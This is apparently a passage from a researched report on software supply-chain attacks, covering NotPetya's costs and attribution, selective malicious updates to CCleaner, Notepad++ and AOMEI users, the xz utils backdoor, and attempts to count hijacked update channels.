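Merck reported that NotPetya cost it about $670 million in 2017, but it told its insurers it had lost more than $1.4 billion, according to the ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*. The purpose of a loss figure affects its size. An insurance claim can cover different items and a longer period, and the claimant has a strong incentive to include every loss.

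Companies that NotPetya never infected also lost money when their suppliers stopped working. Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and some of its port terminals went back to paper. Crosignani and colleagues compared the profits of affected suppliers' customers with those of similar firms, and estimated that the customers lost $7.3 billion, four times the losses of the eight affected suppliers. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. The finding that customers lost money is believable, but the amount is uncertain. *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* (Roland, 2020) reported the estimate from the study's first version, which a revision a year later cut by half.

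The best-known estimate of the worldwide damage, about $10 billion, comes from Tom Bossert, the White House's homeland security adviser at the time. Bossert put the damage at more than $10 billion, while CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* gives estimates of "as much as" that sum. Bossert's figure is an official's estimate, not a sum of company accounts. The eight companies' costs and their customers' estimated losses add up to about $9 billion, but the two totals may be close by coincidence, since it is unclear whether Bossert counted customers' losses. The $9 billion also leaves out every company in Ukraine, where police confirmed more than 2,000 affected firms.

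### Who was responsible

ESET attributed the attack within days to a group it called TeleBots, based on similarities with the group's earlier malware. In February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military. The October 2020 indictment charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and accused four of them of writing parts of NotPetya. It alleges that three of these officers studied M.E.Doc and the Ukrainian tax numbers from about April 2017.

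Russia has denied involvement, and the Justice Department said in its announcement that the charges are only accusations. Still, the technical evidence and the intelligence assessment agree, and the indictment names individuals and describes their tasks in unusual detail.

Attribution also mattered in Merck's insurance case. The insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government, and their consultant concluded with high confidence that NotPetya was very likely the work of people acting for Russia. Merck disputed this. In 2023 the appeals court found that the exclusion did not cover a cyberattack of this kind, so it ruled for Merck without deciding who was responsible.

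### When customers cannot leave

A company that distrusts a supplier can usually switch to another, which gives suppliers a reason to look after security. That reason is weaker when the law requires a type of product and most of the market uses the same one. CyberScoop's *‘Patient zero’ of global ransomware incident was warned and owned before outbreak* reports that Intellect Service had received several warnings about its poor security before the attack. Ukraine's interior minister, Arsen Avakov, accused the company of ignoring them.

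The supplier also failed to find the backdoor when it looked. In an interview in the days after the attack, quoted by Tripwire, the supplier's managing partner, Olesya Linnik, said staff had checked the update "100 times and everything is fine". On 5 July, the day after ESET published its analysis, the company acknowledged that hackers had put malicious code in its updates.

By then police had seized its servers. RFE/RL quoted Avakov as saying that these had begun sending out another virus on the afternoon of 4 July and that the authorities stopped it within about an hour and a half. The police then advised users to switch off every computer running M.E.Doc, according to Voice of America, though firms still had to file their taxes.

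Switching to a competitor would not necessarily have protected customers either. Soon afterwards, attackers compromised the web servers of another Ukrainian maker of accounting software, Crystal Finance Millennium, according to Trend Micro's *Ukraine Hit by New Malware Attacks via a Compromised Web Server*. Ukraine's tax service stopped using M.E.Doc, but the product stayed on the market, and Spivak (2024) recommended it after comparing the programs available in Ukraine.

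Firms that had to keep M.E.Doc could still limit what else it could reach. Talos advised them to run it on a separate network, with no more access than their business required. WPP's case suggests that this can work. Crosignani and colleagues report that its losses were small because it had never fully joined its systems together.

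## CCleaner, Notepad++ and AOMEI updates aimed at selected users

NotPetya's victims knew within hours that something was wrong, because their computers stopped working. Attackers who want to spy for months need to stay unnoticed, which is easier if they touch fewer machines. The SolarWinds intruders ignored most of the customers who had installed their backdoor. In selective delivery, attackers go further and send the malicious update only to chosen users.

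In three other cases, attackers narrowed their attacks in different ways. The CCleaner attackers gave the same altered program to millions of people and chose their victims afterwards. The Notepad++ attackers picked out update requests from particular users. The AOMEI Backupper attackers served malware to anyone who requested an update during a period of a few minutes.

### How the CCleaner attackers picked 40 machines

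CCleaner deletes temporary files and does similar cleanup on Windows PCs. Its maker, Piriform, claimed 2 billion downloads by November 2016. The antivirus company Avast bought Piriform on 18 July 2017, unaware that intruders were already in Piriform's network.

The intruders had got in on 11 March by using the remote-support program TeamViewer to reach an unattended computer belonging to one of CCleaner's developers, according to The Hacker News (2018). Avast's *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (2018) reports that a day later they put an early version of their malware on four Piriform computers, and that on 12 April they added ShadowPad, a remote-control toolkit that recorded what people typed. They reached the build server no later than 4 July, and the update channel was already compromised when Avast bought CCleaner. Avast had first thought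 that the break-in might have started on 3 July, so the known start moved earlier, as it later did at SolarWinds.

Version 5.33 of CCleaner, released on 15 August, contained the malware and carried Piriform's valid signature. Users could download it from the official server until version 5.34 replaced it on 12 September (Cisco Talos, 2017). Only the 32-bit Windows version and a cloud edition contained the malware. Avast put the number of affected users at 2.27 million, far below the 2 billion that some press reports implied.

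The malware did nothing for its first ten minutes, probably to outlast automated tests that run a program only briefly. It quit if the user was not an administrator. Otherwise it sent the attackers' server a description of the computer, including its name, its network and the programs on it.

Cisco Talos obtained files from that server that contained its selection rules. The server compared each computer's network name, internet address and machine name with three lists, and sent a second stage of malware if it found a match. The lists included Cisco's own network and those of other well-known technology companies. The server redirected visitors to Piriform's genuine website if their requests did not look like messages from the malware, so a curious outsider would have seen nothing odd.

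The attackers changed their targets over time. The two companies with the most affected PCs were no longer on the target list when the server went offline, according to Avast's *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident*. Avast concluded that the attackers had removed them after delivering the second stage. The attackers also seem to have looked through the computers that had contacted the server to find more companies worth attacking. Some were internet providers and server hosts, through which the attackers might have reached more victims.

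Talos's copy of the server's database covered only four days, during which more than 700,000 machines contacted the server and 20 received the second stage. Avast later found a backup that went back to 18 August. In these fuller records, which still lack 40 hours, 1,646,536 PCs contacted the server and 40 received the second stage. Those 40 PCs, about one for every 57,000 of the 2.27 million users, all belonged to technology and telecommunications companies.

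Nobody noticed the malware for four weeks. Morphisec, a security company, warned Avast on 12 September. A day later, Talos independently found the installer when a detection product it was testing with customers flagged it. When Talos published its findings, still only one of 64 antivirus engines recognised the file. Avast and the police had the attackers' server shut down on 15 September.

Two Avast executives then wrote in *Clarifying what happened and outlining our next steps in protecting CCleaner customers* (2017) that they believed the second stage had never activated, so users needed only to update. They relied on data from the roughly 30% of CCleaner users who also ran Avast's security software, which would be about 680,000 machines. Talos's database soon showed that the second stage had activated. If the 40 machines had been typical of CCleaner users, about 12 would have been running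 Avast. Either the targeted companies used other security products, or Avast's software missed the second stage.

The mistake affected the advice to users. Updating CCleaner removed the original malware but not anything it had since installed, so Talos told affected users to restore their machines from backups or reinstall everything. Nearly all of them didn't need to do this, but they couldn't easily find out whether they were among the 40.

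It is unclear what the attackers gained. Avast suspects that they meant to install ShadowPad as a third stage, but found no sign of it on customers' PCs. Avast also noted that a second stage on one computer does not prove that the attackers got into the rest of a company's network.

### How chosen Notepad++ users got a different update

Notepad++, maintained by Don Ho, is a text editor popular with programmers and system administrators. In 2025 its website was on a server shared with other customers of its hosting company. Each copy's updater downloaded a manifest from that website and ran the installer the manifest pointed to.

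Attackers broke into a server at Notepad++'s hosting company in June 2025. They did not need to alter the program itself, and Rapid7's *Chrysalis, Notepad++, and Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports no evidence that they touched its source code. AISLE's *The Notepad++ Supply Chain Breach* explains that whoever controls the server that answers update requests can send a malicious manifest to one organisation's internet addresses and the genuine manifest to everyone else.

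A stricter updater would have rejected the malicious file. Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates* describes two weaknesses in the Notepad++ updater. Before version 8.8.8, released in mid-November 2025, attackers could change where it downloaded files from. Before version 8.8.9, it did not check that downloaded files were genuine. The hosting company thought the attackers might have known about these weaknesses, because they searched specifically for the Notepad++ site and the company found no sign in its logs that they had targeted other customers.

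Ho published the hosting company's findings in February 2026, and CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026) reproduces them in full. The attackers lost access to the server on 2 September 2025, when the company updated its core software during scheduled maintenance. But they still had credentials for the company's internal services, which could have let them keep redirecting update requests until 2 December.

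Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) supports this account. Kaspersky saw the first malicious updates in late July and more in September and October, after the attackers had lost the server. An expert who investigated for Ho thought the attack ended on 10 November, while Ho gives 2 December. Both dates can be right if the last attack was on 10 November but the attackers could have launched another until 2 December.

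Kaspersky found about a dozen targeted machines. They belonged to:

- individuals in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia
- a government organisation in the Philippines
- a financial organisation in El Salvador
- an IT service provider in Vietnam.

Kaspersky's products blocked these attacks, so the list is better evidence of whom the attackers targeted than of whom they managed to spy on. By early December 2025, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont had already heard from three organisations, all with interests in East Asia, that had traced break-ins to Notepad++. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, later found affected organisations in the US and Europe, according to Help Net Security's *Notepad++ supply chain attack*. Nobody has published a total, and which victims are known depends partly on whose products they use, because a security company sees mainly its own customers' machines.

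The attackers also replaced their malware and the servers behind it about once a month. Other researchers at first described only the October version, so Kaspersky warned that organisations that searched for traces of that version and found none could have missed an earlier infection.

Ho moved the website to another hosting company and changed the updater. Since version 8.8.9, released on 9 December 2025, the updater has checked the installer's signature and certificate and stopped if either check fails. Ho also began signing the manifest and announced that the updater would require a valid manifest signature from version 8.9.2. Users of older versions still had the old updater, so Ho advised them to download and install the new version by hand.

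Researchers agree that the attackers probably worked for the Chinese state, but disagree about which group they belonged to. Beaumont blamed Zirconium, also called Violet Typhoon. Rapid7 attributed the attack with moderate confidence to Lotus Blossom, a group known for spying on governments and companies in Southeast Asia. DomainTools' *Lotus Blossom (G0030) and the Notepad++ Supply-Chain Espionage Campaign* also names Lotus Blossom, with moderate to high confidence, but it draws heavily on others' published work, so it adds less than a separate investigation would. Rapid7's case is better documented, but it rests on similarities with the group's past behaviour, and Rapid7 says no single piece of evidence settles the matter.

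### Minutes at a time on AOMEI's servers

AOMEI Backupper is a Windows backup program from a company registered in Hong Kong. Between April and July 2026, attackers repeatedly altered configuration files on the company's update servers and restored the originals five to ten minutes later. *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (Google, 2026) says Google's investigators had never before seen an update channel hijacked for such short periods.

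The attackers used the part of the channel that delivers promotional pop-ups. *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* (Santharam, Kumar D and Somasundaram, 2026) explains that the program relied on two configuration files. One named a package to download and gave its hash, and the other told the program to open the download. The program did not check who had written either file, so the attackers could name their own package and supply a matching hash. The pop-up channel could therefore put a new program on users' computers and start it, although few users would think of an advertisement as an update.

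Santharam and colleagues work for ManageEngine, which sells software that records activity on customers' computers. On 28 May, the software recorded AOMEI Backupper installing Radmin, a commercial remote-control tool, at two organisations in different countries. The organisations shared no supplier, administrator or equipment. One of them asked ManageEngine about the installation on 7 June.

By then the file that had installed Radmin had deleted itself, and VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, had no record of its hash. But ManageEngine's records still showed which program had started which, and from which folder, so Santharam and colleagues could tell that the file had arrived through AOMEI's own pop-up system. The attackers' access came from a backdoor installed alongside Radmin, which does not seem to have been running itself.

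ManageEngine warned AOMEI in June. ManageEngine told Martin and Greig (2026), in *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates*, that AOMEI first suggested someone had intercepted the update on its way to customers. That was unlikely because the program fetched its files over an encrypted connection. AOMEI says it investigated, fixed some possible weaknesses and could not find the cause. The attackers then struck at least twice more.

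AOMEI's inspection failed because, after each window, the server again held exactly the files AOMEI had put there. An inspector who compared them with the originals would have found them identical. If the attackers opened one ten-minute window in a day, a single check at a random moment that day would have had a 10 in 1,440 chance of catching them, or about 0.7%. Even hourly checks would have had only a one in six chance.

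In July ManageEngine reported the attack again and gave the exact time of the tampering, which let AOMEI find traces of the intruders in its server logs. AOMEI says it has seen no malicious files since, but ManageEngine had not confirmed that the attackers had lost their access.

The short windows also limited how many users the attackers could reach. If each copy of a program contacts the server once a day, a ten-minute window will reach about one copy in 144. The attackers could not choose which copies, because the server sent the malware to every copy that contacted it during a window. The malware did some selection afterwards, on the victim's computer. It stopped if the computer appeared to be in China, if it could not determine the computer's location, or if it found certain security products.

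The victims Google identified were in IT services, telecommunications and higher education, in almost a dozen countries including the US, Australia, India and Brazil. Google thinks the true number is probably higher. On 20 October AOMEI said it had not yet identified or notified affected customers. According to ManageEngine, Google's report also documents attempts to attack users of AnyViewer, AOMEI's remote-desktop program, but AOMEI says its monitoring of AnyViewer showed nothing unusual.

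No one has publicly identified the attackers. Martin and Greig quote ManageEngine's warning that the exclusion of China does not show where the attackers were based. They may have excluded it to avoid the local police or to mislead investigators.

### Breadth, duration and discovery

| | CCleaner | Notepad++ | AOMEI Backupper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received malicious code | 2.27 million users, of whom 40 PCs got a second stage | About a dozen machines seen by Kaspersky, and others; total unknown | Anyone who asked during a window; total unknown |
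| How long it lasted | Four weeks | Access from June to 2 December 2025 at the latest; malicious updates seen from late July | April to July 2026, for five to ten minutes at a time |
| How it came to light | Two security companies noticed the installer | Victims traced break-ins to Notepad++ | Monitoring software recorded an odd installation at two customers |

The CCleaner attack reached the most people and ended soonest. Any of the 2.27 million could have sent the altered program to an analyst, and two companies found it within a day of each other. The Notepad++ attackers delivered malicious updates for more than three months. The AOMEI campaign lasted about as long, but the tampering itself was very brief. A dozen ten-minute windows would total only two hours. One would expect narrower attacks to last longer, but three cases are too few to prove it, particularly as attackers and detection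 tools both changed between 2017 and 2026.

In each case, outsiders raised the alarm before the supplier did. Activity on customers' computers alerted them, not an inspection of the supplier's servers.

### Why other users' experience is little comfort

People often judge an update by whether others have had trouble with it. This works when everyone receives the same faulty or malicious update. If thousands of people have installed an update and their computers still work, it is probably not destructive like NotPetya.

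When attackers can send a malicious update to selected users, one user can't rule out an attack by checking that other users' copies are clean. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance that attackers have hijacked an update for everybody, and another 1% chance that they have sent a malicious version to this user alone. If a thousand other users then report clean copies, an attack on everybody is almost ruled out. But the chance of an attack on this user alone is still about 1%, because the others would have received clean copies either way.

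Random testing does not help much. An investigator who examined 10,000 of the 2.27 million affected CCleaner machines, picked at random, would have had an 84% chance of finding no second stage. Avast had data on far more machines and still reached the wrong conclusion, because the attackers had not picked their victims at random.

It also matters whom a worried user asks, because a server that selects by internet address can send the malicious version to a whole organisation. A colleague may therefore have the same file, while a researcher who downloads the update at home, or an employee of the supplier who tests it in the office, will get the genuine one. For example, Ho could have updated Notepad++ every day that autumn without seeing anything wrong.

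Any CCleaner user could have found the first malware, because they all received the same altered program, whereas most Notepad++ users never received a malicious file. Someone who did receive one could have exposed it by comparing its hash with that of a copy from another source. Few people will do this by hand for a text editor that seems to be working. Transparency logs, which are public records of releases, are meant to make such comparisons routine.

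### The attacks that nobody finds

All three cases are known because the attackers, through bad luck or carelessness, sent malware to machines with good monitoring or to organisations whose staff could trace a break-in back to an updater. An attacker who sent one malicious update to one person without such protection, and then restored the original files, might leave nothing to discover. Successful selective attacks are therefore the least likely to become public, and the known cases give only a minimum count.

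The records of even the known attacks are incomplete. Google thinks the AOMEI attackers probably tampered with the files at other times that it could not see. Kaspersky would not be surprised to learn of more versions of the Notepad++ malware, and Rapid7 told its customers that a lack of alerts did not prove they were safe. The known victims are mostly organisations. This may well be because spies prefer them, but organisations are also more likely than private individuals to have software that records what an updater does.

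Nobody can work out from the known cases how many attacks went undiscovered, because discovery depends partly on chance. ManageEngine's investigation, for example, began because two of its customers' computers happened to contact AOMEI's server during the same short window. Undiscovered attacks might be rare, because the attackers have to break into a supplier or its hosting company, keep their access for months and want something from a user of that particular program.

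## How a trusted maintainer planted a backdoor in xz utils

In February and March 2024, one of the two maintainers of XZ Utils, a free set of programs for compressing files, published two releases that contained a backdoor. This maintainer, who used the name Jia Tan, had spent more than two years earning the right to publish, and so did not have to break into the update channel as the attackers in the earlier cases did. Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor almost five weeks after the first of these releases. By then, it had reached mostly test versions of Linux.

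### Why a compression library mattered to remote login

Lasse Collin and a few others designed the .xz format between 2005 and 2008. It compresses files to about 70% of their size in the older gzip format, according to the programmer Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). The format became widely used, including for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) cites a count of nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages that depend on xz, directly or through other software. Collin nevertheless maintained xz alone for years as an unpaid hobby.

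Most people who use xz get it from a Linux distribution, such as Debian or Fedora, rather than directly from the project. A distribution collects thousands of programs, builds them from their suppliers' source code and sends them to users as updates. A malicious change to xz therefore had to get into the distributions before it could reach most users' computers.

The attackers targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers over a network. OpenSSH does not itself use xz, but Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora had modified it to notify systemd when it was running. Systemd is the program that starts and manages other programs on many Linux machines. To send that notification, OpenSSH loaded a systemd library, which loaded xz's compression library, liblzma. Code from xz therefore ran inside the program that controls who can log in. Arch Linux and Gentoo had not modified OpenSSH in this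 way, so their login servers did not load liblzma.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Jia Tan's first contribution, on 29 October 2021, was a harmless settings file for text editors. More harmless patches followed, and Collin accepted the first of these in February 2022. In April, someone called Jigar Kumar complained on the project's mailing list that one of Jia Tan's patches was taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four others. In May, someone called Dennis Ens asked whether the Java version of xz still had a maintainer. Collin apologised for being slow and wrote that Jia Tan had been helping and might have a bigger role in future.

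The messages became harsher in June. Kumar wrote that the project would make no progress without a new maintainer and that the current one had lost interest. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. Ens offered sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. On 29 June Collin told the list that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

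Cox thinks the attackers probably invented Kumar and Ens, because many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) analysed the project's code changes, messages and GitHub records, and found other accounts with suspicious patterns of activity but no direct links between them. It is also hard to tell how much the pressure influenced Collin. He was short of time, Jia Tan was doing useful work, and Collin had raised the idea of a bigger role before the harshest messages arrived, so he might have made the same decision without them.

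Jia Tan gained authority in stages:

- By 30 December 2022, Jia Tan could add changes directly to the project's repository.
- On 18 March 2023, Jia Tan published a release for the first time. Collin had published his last one before the attack in January.
- Two days later, Jia Tan became the contact for bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service for open-source software.
- On 19 January 2024, Jia Tan moved the xz website to the code-hosting service GitHub and so gained control of it.

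Przymus and Durieux found that Jia Tan contributed more to documentation and translations than to code, and also answered users' questions and reviewed other people's changes competently. Only eight of the commits, or recorded changes, that Jia Tan made over 2.6 years contained malicious code. Even in hindsight, Przymus and Durieux find this record hard to distinguish from that of an enthusiastic, honest volunteer.

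Harmless-looking changes prepared the way for the backdoor. In June 2023, somebody called Hans Jansen supplied code that let xz choose the fastest version of a function as a program started. The two maintainers accepted it, and the backdoor later used the same mechanism to take control early in startup. Jansen may have been an accomplice, since he returned in 2024 to promote the malicious release.

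OSS-Fuzz could not properly test this feature, so Jia Tan asked Google to switch the feature off during tests. According to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024), a bot marked the request as ready to accept because Jia Tan was a listed contact with a history of work on xz. A Google engineer later pointed out that projects decide which parts of their code OSS-Fuzz tests. By becoming a maintainer, Jia Tan had also gained influence over one of the outside checks on the project.

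### A backdoor in two parts

On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added several test files to the public repository. Two of them held most of the backdoor in disguised form. Compression software needs test files, including deliberately damaged ones, to check that it handles them correctly. People cannot read a compressed file directly, and the project's documentation had long explained that developers had made many of the test files by hand, so there was no source code to inspect. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, pointed out that no test in the first malicious release used the two files containing the backdoor code.

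These files did nothing without a build script that extracted the hidden code and added it to liblzma. Jia Tan put that script only in the release archive, a package of source code that the project prepared for each new version. Many distributions built xz from this archive, so they received the script, but people reading the public repository could not see it. Collin, who posts as Larhzu, confirms in *xz backdoor* that the script was never in the repository.

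An extra file in the archive was not suspicious in itself, because projects often generate build files when they make a release, to save others the work. In *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, the Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen listed the differences between the archive and the repository for a later, clean version of xz. Four of the files found only in the archive together contained more than 63,000 lines, while the clean version of the script that Jia Tan altered has 274 lines.

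Attackers had hidden backdoors in release packages before. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) gives the file-transfer programs vsFTPd and ProFTPD as examples. Jia Tan kept most of the malicious code in the repository, in a form nobody could read, so that the release package needed only a small addition.

The script added the backdoor only when someone was building a Debian-style or Fedora-style package for Linux on standard 64-bit PC processors. Freund thought the packaging condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. The distributions inserted the backdoor on their own build servers by following the instructions in the archive, whereas at SolarWinds, malware on the supplier's build server had inserted it.

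Once installed, the backdoor replaced a function that OpenSSH used to check the keys of people logging in. If a login attempt used the attackers' key, the backdoor ran the command it contained with full administrator rights before the login was complete. Everyone else could log in as usual. Sending a command required the attackers' private key, so other criminals who discovered the backdoor could not use it, and defenders could not test for it by trying to get in. According to Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024), nobody has seen the attackers send a command, so what they planned to run is unknown.

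### Five weeks in test versions

Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 on 24 February. Debian added it to "unstable", the version its developers work on, two days later, and to "testing", which becomes the next stable release, on 5 March. Fedora included it in its development version, Rawhide, and in the beta of Fedora 40. NixOS, another distribution, also shipped the malicious release (Malka, 2025, *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*), but its login server did not load liblzma.

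The attackers soon had two problems. On 4 March, testers of Fedora and related distributions began to see errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks programs for memory faults. A day later, systemd's developers accepted a change that removed liblzma from their library, as part of a general effort to reduce what systemd loaded. Cox thinks this change would have defeated the attack. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that the attackers knew it was coming and hurried. Przymus and Durieux give a compatible explanation, connecting the timing to upcoming releases from Debian and Red Hat, the company behind Fedora.

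Jia Tan published a misleading fix for the Valgrind errors, then quietly changed the hidden files to remove the real cause and released version 5.6.1 on 9 March. Jia Tan had been emailing a Fedora developer since late February to get the new version into Fedora 40. On 25 March Hans Jansen asked Debian to adopt 5.6.1, and accounts with no other trace online supported the request. Debian adopted it two days later.

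On 28 March, while Jia Tan was asking Ubuntu to adopt the backdoored version too, Freund privately reported the backdoor to Debian and other distributions. Debian returned to an older version the same day, and Freund published his findings on 29 March. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which the attackers used the backdoor.

### How Freund found it

In a comment on the LWN news site's article *A backdoor in xz* (2024), Freund says he was running precise speed tests and wanted the processor as idle as possible. He noticed OpenSSH using a surprising amount of processor time on login attempts that failed immediately because the usernames were wrong. This is often described slightly differently, as Freund noticing slow logins. He traced the processor time to code in liblzma that his tool could not match to any named function. He then remembered an odd Valgrind error from his automated tests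 of the PostgreSQL database a few weeks earlier.

Freund found that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Much of the delay came from the backdoor searching lists of function names in the computer's memory. He first assumed that someone had tampered with Debian's package, but he found the same code in the xz project's own archives. He thought it less likely that somebody had taken over Jia Tan's computer than that Jia Tan was involved, because Jia Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

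### Openness and luck

Some people see the case as a success for open source, because outsiders could inspect the code and expose the attack. Others think everyone was lucky. Openness explains how quickly people understood the backdoor, but it had much less to do with how Freund discovered it.

Freund had no role in the xz project and wrote that he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer. He could still compare the archive with the repository, see which account had added the files, and publish a detailed explanation. Another developer, Florian Weimer, extracted the malicious code for separate study. Lins and colleagues call this a major strength of open source because experts of many kinds can investigate at once. FireEye, by contrast, had to decompile Orion before it could find SUNBURST.

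But all this happened after Freund had become suspicious. Nobody found the backdoor by reading the code, even though most of the backdoor was in a public repository for almost five weeks. Jia Tan also made a malicious change there in ordinary readable text. Linux has a security feature that limits what a program can do, and the xz build checked whether it was available. Jia Tan added a tiny typing error that made this check always fail. The records list Collin as the committer, and Cox thinks Collin probably missed the error.

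Kekäläinen audited the Debian package and concluded that a diligent developer importing the new version could not have noticed the backdoor with reasonable effort. The only visible clue he found was the altered script's version number, which was 30, while genuine copies had numbers such as 3 or 5. He thought the backdoor would probably have gone undetected for months or years if it had not slowed down logins.

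An LWN commenter, mdeslaur, argued that people spotted the malicious code easily because the archive did not match the repository. The mismatch helped Freund once he was looking, but it had not alerted any distribution in February. In the Debian mailing list discussion *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), developers disagreed about whether building from the repository would have helped. One thought the attackers would have put the script in the repository too. Another replied that more developers now build and test from repositories, which might have made the script easier to notice.

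The same gap existed in many other projects. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on. Only 10 used the archive that a code-hosting service generates automatically from the repository. The researchers could not establish the source of nine others, and the rest used archives that the projects had prepared or distributed separately.

Public code also needs people to read it, and xz had only around ten active members in its chat channel. In *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks*, Yan, Luo and colleagues (2026) designed a risk score with the xz attack in mind and applied it to 66 important Debian packages. The most common weakness was in the projects' communities, which they assessed using measures such as how many people followed a project, how often changes went in without review and how easily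 a contributor could become a maintainer. They also found that existing scoring tools largely overlook this kind of infiltration. The results suggest that xz was not unusual in having few people to check its maintainers' work, though a poor score does not mean that anyone has attacked a project.

Freund wrote that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences". It took someone who measured performance closely, was using a test version of Debian and remembered an error from weeks before. It also took persistence, since many people would have ignored half a second of processor time. When Freund was interviewed on the podcast Oxide (2024), the hosts credited his habit of digging into details.

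If Freund had missed the backdoor, someone else might have investigated later, because it slowed logins on every affected machine. But by then it might have reached the stable versions of Debian and Red Hat's products, where the attackers could have used it. They might also have fixed the slowdown, as they had fixed the Valgrind errors.

Automated checks could make such discoveries depend less on chance. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini, on the library compiled from version 5.6.0 and from an older, clean version. Each model summarised the differences between the two builds, then classified the newer one as malicious or not. GPT-5 correctly classified it as malicious using either model's summaries, but GPT-5 mini did so only when using GPT-5's.

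This method examines the finished program, so it could work even when the malicious code is missing from the public source. However, the models' training data may have included descriptions of the xz attack. A test on one famous backdoor also cannot show how many false alarms the method would produce across thousands of ordinary updates.

### An attacker with the right to publish

Jia Tan made the malicious archives and signed them with a key that distributions already accepted, so there was no need to steal a password or signing key. Björn Persson noted on a Fedora mailing list that Fedora's package had included the matching public key since May 2023. Anyone who checked the signature would have correctly concluded that the archive came from an authorised xz maintainer.

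Jia Tan's position also made the clean-up harder. After a break-in, a supplier can change the stolen passwords and return to the last good release. With xz, people had to doubt everything Jia Tan had contributed since 2021. GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts and reinstated Collin's on 2 April. Debian stopped building packages and rebuilt its build machines in case the malicious version had affected them.

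Collin reviewed the project's changes one by one. In his review notes on the project's website, Tukaani, he reports no sign that anyone had forged the names recorded on them. He published clean releases on 29 May, two months after Freund's announcement. He could move the project back to its original website because he had kept sole control of that site and its copy of the repository. Jia Tan had only ever had access to what was on GitHub.

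Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether one person or several used the name. Lins and colleagues suggest that projects could verify people's identities before making them maintainers. Debian already has members meet newcomers in person and check their documents. But attackers can steal identities, and Lins and colleagues warn that bribing an existing maintainer may be cheaper than spending years building a false identity. A bribed maintainer would pass an identity check and could have an honest record until the first malicious release.

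## How often update channels are hijacked

The attacks on SolarWinds, M.E.Doc and xz are famous partly because they were unusual, so they are a poor guide to how often attackers hijack update channels. Several organisations have tried to count such attacks, and their totals range from a handful of cases to thousands of malicious packages, mainly because they count different things.

### About a quarter of publicly reported attacks

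Since 2020, the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, has published a list of attacks on software suppliers. The first edition, *Breaking trust*, covered ten years of public reports. An incident counted as an attack if someone added malicious code to software on its way to users in order to reach a target further along. *Software supply chain security* (Loomis, Scott and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first edition included 82 attacks and 33 disclosures, which are flaws that attackers could have used in this way.

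The Atlantic Council's *Breaking Trust Database Codebook* (2020) counts an update as hijacked if the attacker compromised an update server or otherwise spread malware through "an established update system". *Survey of Supply Chain Attacks* (Schneier, 2020) quotes a summary that puts hijacked updates at 27% of the total. The total could be the 82 attacks or all 115 entries, which gives about 22 or 31 hijacked updates. That is two or three publicly known cases a year worldwide.

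The share hardly changed as the list grew. It was 26% in a presentation by the Atlantic Council (2021), which covered 103 attacks and 36 disclosures. The later *Breaking Trust* (Herr, Loomis and colleagues, 2021) covered 117 attacks and 44 disclosures, and the share was 25%. Both use versions of the same list, so the second figure doesn't independently confirm the first. By 2023 the list had 168 attacks, about twice as many as in 2020.

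States were more likely than other attackers to hijack updates. The first edition attributes eleven attacks to China, eight of which hijacked updates. Criminals carried out most of the attacks through app stores and open-source packages.

The definition leaves some room for judgement. *Breaking trust* opens with a power company employee installing a fake Flash Player update. An attacker who only imitates an update has not hijacked the real channel, so the share is too high if *Breaking trust* counts cases like this one. The paper describes its list as a consistent but not random sample, and draws no conclusions from it about how often attacks happen.

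The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2021), found 24 supply-chain attacks between January 2020 and early July 2021. It counted only cases in which both a supplier and its customers were attacked, so it left out malicious packages that merely had names similar to well-known ones. Attackers targeted the supplier's code in 66% of the cases. In 12%, or about three cases, they targeted its processes, a category that includes updates, backups and certificate signing.

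Those three cases are not a count of hijacked updates. In July 2021 criminals used a malicious update to spread ransomware to customers of Kaseya, an IT management company, but ENISA recorded the target as "pre-existing software". The SolarWinds attack, in which intruders altered Orion during the build, could reasonably come under "code".

ENISA also forecast four times as many attacks in 2021 as in 2020. It had found eight from 2020 and 16 from roughly the first half of 2021, a rate that would give 32 over a full year. But it dated attacks by when someone reported them, and the discovery of the SolarWinds backdoor in December 2020 probably made investigators and journalists look harder for such attacks.

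### Axios and the surge in malicious packages

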